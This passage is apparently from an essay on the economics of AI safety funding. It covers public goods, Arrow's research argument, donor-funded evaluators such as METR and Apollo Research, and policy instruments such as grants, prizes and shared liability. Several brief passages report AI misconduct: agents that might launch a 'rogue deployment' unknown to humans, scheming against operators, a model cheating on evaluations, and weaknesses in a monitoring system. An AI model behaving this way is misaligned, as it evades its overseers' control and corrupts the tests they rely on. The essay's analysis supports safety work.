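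Mandates increase sales more reliably than anything else on the list. A mandate can multiply revenue without changing the share of value that sellers keep, as it did with cars. It can also keep sellers in business when their work is poor, as it did with credit-rating agencies.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Statin patients are both the customers and the people at risk, so statins are a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk but a better guide to a tool that stops a company's own agent from deleting its databases. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average for innovations that mostly made ordinary goods cheaper, so it should not serve as a forecast for safety companies.

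Researchers could learn what worked in car safety from tens of thousands of deaths a year, and NHTSA could then show how many lives a particular part saved. Everyday AI failures may soon produce similar records, but nobody can measure a fall in the rate of a disaster that has never happened. Suppliers can also sell seat belts for every new car, while a safety method for a frontier model may have fewer than ten possible buyers.

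Cybersecurity is a much closer match for AI safety, because attackers adapt, outsiders bear part of the harm and buyers struggle to judge quality. But it is also the industry for which nobody can calculate the share of value kept, so its sales figures are not evidence that returns rise with risk.

Vaccine makers sold their product after the disaster had started, when every government could see what it was losing, whereas whoever prevents an AI catastrophe has to be paid beforehand, by people who may doubt that one is coming. The closest match in the vaccine record is spare manufacturing capacity for a pandemic that hasn't happened yet. Castillo and colleagues thought such capacity would be very valuable but that markets would not provide it on their own.

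## Safety work that has no paying customer

Nobody buys spare vaccine capacity before a pandemic unless a government decides to, and some AI safety work is in the same position. The clearest cases are:

- **Reducing risks too large for anyone to compensate.** A developer gains nothing from containment that shrinks a disaster if the smaller one would still bankrupt it.
- **Alignment research**, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rivals can use a published method for free.
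- **Evaluation for the public.** Voters, regulators and possible victims all gain from an honest test of a frontier model, but none of them hired the tester.

### Public goods and free riders

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. An oil reserve is a private good because both are true of it. Ocean fish are a common good, since anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, since many people can use it at once but only if the owner lets them in. Disease eradication and published safety knowledge are public goods, since one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept out.

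A company can refuse to license a safety method to its rivals, so the method can be a club good for as long as it is kept secret or licensed. But the lower risk of catastrophe it produces is a public good from the start, because a company can't prevent a pandemic only for the people who paid. Even a perfectly protected invention would therefore earn money only from the developers that install it, not from the billions of people it makes safer.

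Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and countries to hold back on safety work because each can benefit from what the others do without sharing the cost. They also describe an exception, which economists call a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. The pandemic screening system described earlier is worth $1 billion a year to the world. A country that would suffer a quarter of the losses gains $250 million a year, so it should buy the system alone if the annual price is lower than that. A country that would suffer 1% of the losses gains only $10 million a year and will probably wait for others to buy it.

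The largest economies are therefore the most plausible customers for protection against catastrophe. They are also rivals in AI, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated moves by great powers could speed up the race between them. Some safety methods also make AI more capable, so a government might pay for one and decline to share it.

### Arrow's argument about research

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* is the classic account of why companies spend too little on research. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Discovering it costs the same no matter how many companies use it. Buyers can't judge its value until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Research also often fails, and insuring researchers against failure would give them less reason to succeed.

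Arrow concluded that companies would underinvest in research, most of all in basic research. He also saw that charging for a discovery is wasteful, because the price keeps out people who could have used it at no extra cost. In AI safety that waste is dangerous, since a rival that won't pay for a safety method can still release its model without it, and the model's failures can hurt anyone.

Suppose an alignment method would cost $20 million to develop and, allowing for the chance that the research fails, would save each of five developers an expected $6 million in damages. Together they would gain $30 million, so the research would be worthwhile for them as a group. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $14 million if the others could copy the result. The benefit to everyone else might be far larger than $30 million, but it wouldn't add to any developer's profits.

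Economists call the benefit that reaches the other four a spillover. Training on human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, is a well-documented example. Trout traces how other work refined it. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, which has a model, rather than a person, judge answers against a written list of principles. OpenAI later published deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Each company built on work that a competitor had paid for. People also carried knowledge between companies. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper while at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic.

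Companies invested heavily in human feedback, even though others copied the technique, because it helped sell chatbots. Trout thinks this is typical of small improvements to established methods. He is more worried about exploratory work, such as designing AI systems with provable safety guarantees, which may take years, may fail and would help every competitor if it succeeded.

Trout's evidence that developers neglect this work is suggestive. He cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said the field should give safety research more priority or much more. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many respondents wanted it to have more priority,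 but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But researchers tend to favour more research, and a survey of opinions can't measure how much funding is missing.

### What a developer gets back from publishing

Developers still publish safety research, so they must get something for it. Many researchers want to publish, and a company that lets them can recruit them more easily. The developer in the example was $14 million short. A paper would close that gap if it attracted seven strong researchers who would otherwise have cost $2 million each to recruit.

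Publishing also lets outsiders check a method, which makes customers and regulators more likely to trust it. If a developer's method becomes the standard and a regulator adopts it, the developer has less to change than its rivals.

These returns weaken Arrow's argument but don't defeat it. They are largest for research that impresses other researchers. A careful test showing that a containment system leaks may prevent more harm than an elegant new training method, yet it attracts fewer recruits and may frighten customers. Part of the recruiting gain is also a loss to rivals, since a researcher who joins one developer isn't available to another. These returns don't support the strong form of the claim, because prestige doesn't grow with the size of the disaster a paper helps prevent.

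An organization that sells nothing can also gain influence over standards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, sketched an early version of the policies under which a developer adds safeguards as tests show its models becoming more dangerous. Many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily. METR collected no fee from any of them.

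### Who pays for it now

Donors finance most of the non-profit work. FAR.AI, a research group, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Many grants are far smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology announced a programme on AI systems that improve themselves, built around an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

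Campaigning for oversight also depends on donations, because it would be hard to charge AI companies for it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the launch of AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to argue that outsiders should audit frontier models.

Taxpayers pay for the state institutes. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for outside alignment research, with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund is about the size of one project in the example.

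Some of the value of government testing goes directly to developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American and British institutes found weaknesses in the company's products, which it then fixed. OpenAI says such work strengthens its safeguards, raises industry standards and increases the adoption of AI. If so, public money improved a commercial product, and OpenAI keeps the revenue from the extra sales. The spending may still have been good value for the public, because the products' users are safer too.

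Developers contribute mostly in kind, by giving evaluators free use of their models and access to staff and documents. This support costs developers much less than it is worth to evaluators, who have no other way to study an unreleased model. It also leaves evaluators dependent on support that developers can withdraw.

### METR's income and its rules

METR, which evaluates AI models, received 99.7% of its 2024 revenue from contributions and the rest from investment income. It sold no services. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces its tax filing, METR had revenue of $13.6 million that year and spent $8.2 million. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million of a $38 million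 award for a joint project with the research institute RAND.

Donors have since become much more generous. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months to METR, which had around 35 employees. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024, but only about nine hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It would pay about 100 specialists for a year at the $700,000 each assumed earlier for a licensed verifier.

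METR can't find those people quickly. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money. It now advertises salaries of up to $503,000, while nobody listed in its 2024 filing received more than about $270,000 in total. It also loses people it has trained. Rajiv Dattani, listed in the filing as chief operating officer, went on to co-found the insurance start-up AIUC, so METR's donors indirectly helped to prepare one of its founders.

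METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and its funding rules have grown stricter. In a fundraising appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This costs METR a lot of potential funding, because those companies employ many of the people who are both worried about AI and rich enough to help.

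METR's remaining donors include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. Geoff Ralston, who wrote the best-known case for making safety profitable, also donates. METR has one small paying customer, the European AI Office, which has hired it for technical help assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

METR refuses money from developers, but they still support it with "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR discloses this as a conflict of interest it can't fully avoid, since it needs access to the models to test them.

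### Who benefited from the test at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, and that OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators have not checked the fixes.

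At $700,000 a year each, two specialists cost about $81,000 for three weeks, not counting preparation or writing. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its own defences in exchange for some staff time. Its customers gained because one of the weaknesses in the report concerned a product they use. Everyone else gained if the monitoring now catches an agent that it would have missed. METR received no fee, only experience and a stronger case for asking other developers for the same access.

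The public learned much less than OpenAI did. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Another developer that relies on a similar monitoring system might have the same weaknesses and be unable to learn about them from the summary. This is the waste Arrow described, since the information already exists and more people could use it at almost no cost.

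OpenAI had understandable reasons for secrecy. A full account could help an attacker, and AI companies worry that evaluators working inside several firms will carry trade secrets from one to another. A sensible compromise would let evaluators warn other developers privately, though a developer might then be slower to give them access.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At $700,000 each, those six people would cost METR's donors $4.2 million a year. Anthropic can mention this close examination to customers, investors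 and regulators, so some of the value METR creates goes to Anthropic as U, the gain from proof of safety.

METR's broadest work has no single beneficiary. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published for anyone to read, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that report's conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. An insurer might have paid for that finding, but its competitors would soon have inferred it from the insurer's new exclusions.

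### Evaluators with something to sell

Apollo Research began as a non-profit project but later chose a different source of income. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its evaluations was growing fast and that it expected to have trouble meeting that demand under its old structure. It set up a separate product team to build its monitoring tools and added governance rules meant to protect its mission.

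By May, Apollo Research had one monitoring team doing both research and product work, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The team's monitors look for immediate problems, such as an agent leaking secrets, and for future ones, such as an agent secretly working against its operators, which Apollo calls scheming. Apollo was also still studying scheming and testing models with developers, so the change doesn't seem to have ended the work that has no ordinary customer. But the change is less than a year old, and the harder choice will come when a large client wants a feature that does nothing to reduce extreme risks.

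A useful condition for products of this kind, set by Hobbhahn of Apollo, is that improving them for the customer should also improve frontier safety. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay who was thinking of building such monitors suggested testing this by asking whether a company that cared only about money would build the same thing. If it would, the start-up adds little safety, and might even speed up the use of agents that businesses currently distrust. A monitor for leaked secrets probably fails this test, since large vendors already sell similar tools. A monitor for scheming probably passes it today, but few deployers are asking for one.

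Developers will pay much more to learn whether people like their models than to learn whether those models might escape their control. LMArena's users compare answers from different AI systems, and the company sells evaluations based on their preferences. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and its paid service reached an annual rate of more than $30 million within four months of launch (LMArena, 2026). It works with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Developers can earn back what they spend on these evaluations by making a more popular model. They give METR tokens for assessing whether a model might escape their control.

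### Ways to pay for the rest

Each of the main proposals would change the figures in the alignment example, where a developer spent $20 million on research and got back $6 million. The table assumes that the research has a one-in-four chance of success and that the developer shares the result.

| Instrument | What would persuade the developer | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public grant | $14 million towards the research | Taxpayers, even if the research fails |
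| Tax credit | A credit of 70% of the cost | Taxpayers, through lost revenue |
| Government purchasing | A contract bringing $14 million in profit, on condition that it does the work | Taxpayers, through the contract price |
| Prize | At least $56 million | Taxpayers, only if the research succeeds |
| Shared residual liability | No payment, because its own gain rises to $30 million | Frontier developers, if a disaster happens |

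**Public grants** are the standard answer to Arrow's problem, and Trout considers them essential for exploratory safety research. The government pays in advance and can require publication, so nobody has to sell the result. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a forum proposal, goes further and suggests that governments fund companies that provide containment systems, monitoring and certification for advanced AI but never develop such AI themselves.

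The main objection to government grants is that officials have to pick the projects and pay for effort whether or not it leads anywhere. The field may also be short of researchers rather than money. If so, larger grants mostly raise salaries, and METR's trouble in hiring suggests that this is already happening. Higher salaries should attract more people in time, so steady funding over several years would probably achieve more than a sudden large sum.

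**Tax credits** let a company subtract part of its safety spending from its tax bill, and they leave the choice of projects to people who know the technology. But a credit changes the decision only for projects that were already close to profitable. With a 20% credit, the research in the example would still cost the developer $16 million for a return of $6 million, so it would not go ahead. The credit would instead go to work the developer already planned to do, including training that makes a chatbot both safer and more popular. Tax inspectors would have great trouble separating the safety work from the commercial work. A developer that makes a loss, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, would gain nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash.

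**Government purchasing** lets a state use its position as a large customer to support safety work. A government can buy the work directly, as the European AI Office does from METR, or buy models only from developers that meet certain conditions. Meeting those conditions can cost a developer relatively little. The $8.4 million verification described earlier, for example, would cost less than 1% of the value of a $1 billion contract. But a government buys what its departments want, which may not be what protects the public. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example.

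**Prizes and advance purchase commitments** pay only for success. A prize is a lump sum for solving a stated problem. Under an advance purchase commitment, governments promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops one that meets a standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and manufacturers later supplied them. Because those vaccines were already close to market, the commitment rewarded production more than invention.

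The standard for awarding a prize is hard to write for AI safety. A clinical trial can establish that a vaccine works, but no accepted test establishes that a model will never deceive its developer. The model may also cheat on the test. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by finding hidden information, according to Business Standard, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A $56 million prize for passing a flawed test would buy false assurance. Prizes would suit narrower problems better, such as building an isolated test environment that a team of professional attackers fails to break out of within a month. Prizes also favour organisations that can afford to fail three times out of four, which excludes most non-profits.

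**Shared residual liability**, described earlier as a way to push developers into a mutual, would make all developers pay what a bankrupt one could not. In the example, suppose a catastrophe at any one of the five would cost more than all five own, so that each would lose everything wherever it happened. A safety method used by all five would then save its inventor $6 million by reducing its own risk and another $6 million by reducing each of its four rivals' risks. The total saving of $30 million would exceed the method's $20 million cost.

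Unlike the other instruments, the liability would therefore make a developer want its rivals to copy its safety work. If it kept the method secret, it would save only $6 million. Developers would also have a reason to fund evaluators who could look inside every company, a service that now depends on donors.

The main objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones, while the careless ones would have little more reason to be careful. A start-up with $100 million would still lose only $100 million if it caused the disaster. Its larger rivals would have a strong motive to restrain it but no right to inspect it, and if the law gave them that right, they might use it to hold back a competitor. As with a mutual, the developers could still lose no more than their combined assets, which would limit what they gained from preventing a disaster larger than that.
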